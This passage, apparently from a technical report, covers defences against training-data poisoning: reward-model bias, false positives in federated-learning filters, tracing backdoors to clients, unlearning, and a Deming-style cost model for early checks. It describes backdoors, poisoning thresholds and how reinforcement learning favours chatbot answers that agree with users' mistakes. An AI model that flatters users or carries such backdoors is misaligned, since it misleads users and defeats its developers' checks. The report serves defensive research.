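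A reward model can thus be right about most questions and still make a chatbot worse on the rest, which its average accuracy doesn't reveal. An audit of the finished chatbot should therefore concentrate on biases the raters probably had. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, since they may believe the mistake in the question. If so, a chatbot trained on ratings from ordinary users needs more of this testing than one trained on ratings from hired raters.

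The researchers also derive the smallest correction that stops the amplification, which is to subtract points from answers that agree with a mistake. In the example, the right penalty is $\delta$. Applying the penalty requires a program that recognises such answers, and reinforcement learning would then favour the ones the program misses. The correction therefore replaces one check's errors with another's, although the new errors may be smaller.

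### How false positives spread

Rejecting an honest contributor also affects later checks, because it changes what counts as normal. Suppose the data of the five clients in the earlier example favour values of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 and, for the children's hospital, 3 for a weight that starts at 0. In the first round, the hospital's update is about three times as large as the others' average. If the server rejects it, the weight moves to 1.075, which suits the other four. In the next round, their updates have an average size of 0.125, while the hospital's is 1.925, about 15 times as large. If the server had kept the hospital's first update, the weight would have moved to 1.46 and the ratio would have been 4.

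The earlier rejection makes the hospital look more suspicious when a check compares the sizes of updates. It also keeps the model from improving for the hospital's patients. As a partial remedy, Abacha and colleagues calculate the overall direction of training from all clients, including those their method has flagged. A wrongly flagged hospital then still influences what counts as normal, but attackers also influence it.

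A reference set can cause the same problem even if it contains no poison. FLTrust typically relies on fewer than 100 examples on the server. *FoggyTrust* (2026) points out that when clients' data differ, such a small set may not represent all of them, and honest updates then look untrustworthy. Filtering by clients can make this worse. In the ProtegoFed tests, a filter that ran only on local data flagged many clean examples on one client. If a client deletes clean examples and trains on the rest, its update may also look odd to the server.

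The final audit may not reveal this. If the developer takes test data only from accepted contributors, the test set will include no children. Even if children make up 5 percent of the test cases and the model's accuracy for them falls from 90 to 60 percent, overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points. The audit has to report results for each group and include cases from contributors that earlier checks rejected.

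Checks on raters can narrow a dataset in a similar way. If a company dismisses raters who often disagree with the majority and then picks golden questions on which the remaining raters agree, new raters who share the dismissed raters' views will fail the test.

Unlike misses, false positives add up when checks are independent. Three independent checks that each wrongly flag 5 percent of good items will together flag about 14 percent. If the checks tend to make the same mistakes, the total is lower, but the errors fall repeatedly on the same people.

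A later check's alarms also become less reliable when an earlier check has worked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contributions are bad, and a filter catches 80 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones. It flags 80 bad contributions and 45 good ones, so 64 percent of its alarms are correct. That leaves 20 bad contributions among 875. If the next check has the same rates, only 27 percent of its alarms will be correct. If it catches just 20 percent of the remaining bad contributions, with the same false alarm rate, only 9 percent will be correct. It would make sense to reject what the filter flags but have a person review what the later check flags.

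### What an audit can repair

Audit findings can also help with the earlier checks. If auditors reconstruct a trigger, the developer can search the training data for it. Two poisoned examples found this way would be enough to run SAGE on an image dataset, which might uncover the rest of the attack.

*Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method for tracing bad behaviour on as little as one test example back to the training examples responsible. Retraining without those examples removed several kinds of poisoning. But the developer must have kept the training data and be able to afford the retraining.

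Retraining also works only if tracing finds enough of the poison. *Potion* (2024) tested cases where only part of it had been identified. Retraining from scratch without that part removed 40.68 percent of the poison's effect, because the remaining examples taught the model the trigger again. Weakening the parts of the existing model most involved in the known poison removed 93.72 percent. This is plausible because the known and unknown examples share a trigger, so weakening the model's response to some also weakens its response to the others.

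Machine unlearning methods, which aim to remove the influence of particular data without retraining, are less dependable than that result suggests. *MUBox* (2025) tested several on an image classifier, with all the poisoned data known. Two preserved accuracy but barely reduced the effect of wrong labels, and another lost accuracy when the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *Position* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, cites a 2025 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoned data across several attacks and types of model. After any repair, the developer has to repeat the audit that found the fault.

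In federated learning, the server has no training data to search, but it can keep the clients' updates. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes a system that stores the shared model and every client's update from selected rounds. If someone later finds an input that the model gets wrong because of an attack, the server uses these records to identify the clients responsible. The stored rounds should include some early ones, because Zhao and colleagues found that the signs of a backdoor fade once the model has learned it. The server's records can trace the fault only as far as the client, so an honest hospital with poisoned data would need its own records to trace it further.

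With secure aggregation, the server can store only the sum of the clients' updates for each round, so it can't look back at what any one client sent. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) lists designs that let a server remove a client's influence while individual updates stay hidden. Some of them add random noise, which can reduce accuracy, and secure aggregation makes the removal procedure more complicated. Somebody also still has to know which client to remove.

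*VeilFL* (2026) allows a client to be identified only after its hidden updates have failed a set number of checks. Until then, the system records each failure and can link it to the same client's earlier ones without revealing who the client is. This suits clients that repeatedly send invalid updates. But the system never opens the updates it accepts, so it can't identify a client whose backdoor passed the check and was discovered months later.

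Anonymous uploads to a public hub cause a similar problem, because the hub may be unable to tell who made a file or what data went into it. With paid raters, the developer usually has the necessary records and can fit a new reward model without one person's ratings, but it also needs to retrain the chatbot that learned from the old reward model.

Privacy and repair therefore conflict in many of these cases, and contributors should know before training which one the project has chosen. A hospital consortium could keep individual updates in encrypted storage that opens only if several members agree. The consortium could then still trace a fault, but the stored updates would be a privacy risk for as long as they existed.

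### When an early check pays

Factories have long had to decide whether to inspect parts on arrival or wait for the finished product to fail. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes a rule from W. Edwards Deming, an American expert on quality control. Let $p$ be the share of defective parts, $k_1$ the cost of inspecting one part, and $k_2$ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective one. Inspecting everything costs $k_1$ per part, while inspecting nothing costs $p\,k_2$ on average. The cheapest policy is therefore to inspect every part if

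$$p > \frac{k_1}{k_2}$$

and none if $p$ is smaller. Inspecting half the parts costs the average of the two, so it is never the cheapest choice.

One of Deming's examples concerns paperwork in a department store. Checking a transaction cost $0.25, correcting a mistake later cost $500, and one transaction in 1,000 contained a mistake. Without checks, mistakes cost an average of $0.50 per transaction, so the store saved money by checking every transaction.

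The rule assumes that inspection is perfect and that a final test catches every defective product before it leaves. Neither is true of the checks in this report. If a check has detection rate $d$ and false-positive rate $f$, and a share $m$ of the items are bad, checking an item prevents an average loss of $m\,d\,L$, where $L$ is the loss a bad item causes further on. The check itself costs $c$, and each false alarm costs $h$. An early check therefore pays when

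$$m\,d\,L > c + (1-m)\,f\,h$$

With a perfect check, $d$ is 1 and $f$ is 0, and this becomes Deming's rule.

The loss $L$ depends on the later checks. If an audit would catch a share $a$ of the bad items before release, at a repair cost of $R$ each, and every item it missed did harm worth $H$, then

$$L = aR + (1-a)H$$

A weak audit makes early screening more valuable, because more bad items would otherwise cause harm. But $a$, the audit's detection rate, has to be the rate for items that the early check would have caught. If both checks are good only at finding crude attacks, the audit would have caught nearly all these items anyway. The early check then saves little more than the repair work, and subtle attacks get past both checks.

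The formula also counts the damage from each bad item separately, which doesn't work for backdoors that need a minimum number of poisoned documents, like those in Souly and colleagues' experiments. With such a backdoor, a filter that removes 95% of the poisoned documents may prevent the whole loss if it reduces them from 1,000 to 50, but none of it if it reduces them from 10,000 to 500. For these attacks, the developer should replace $m\,d$ with an estimate of how much the filter lowers the chance that an attack succeeds.

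Deming's rule applies only when the share of defective parts is stable, so even a factory that skips routine inspection has to sample enough parts to confirm that the share hasn't changed. Stability is harder to maintain when attackers can respond to the checking policy. If a developer stops checking because poison is rare, poisoning becomes easier and may become more common. Developers therefore have reason to keep checking a random share of contributions even when they would check none under Deming's rule.
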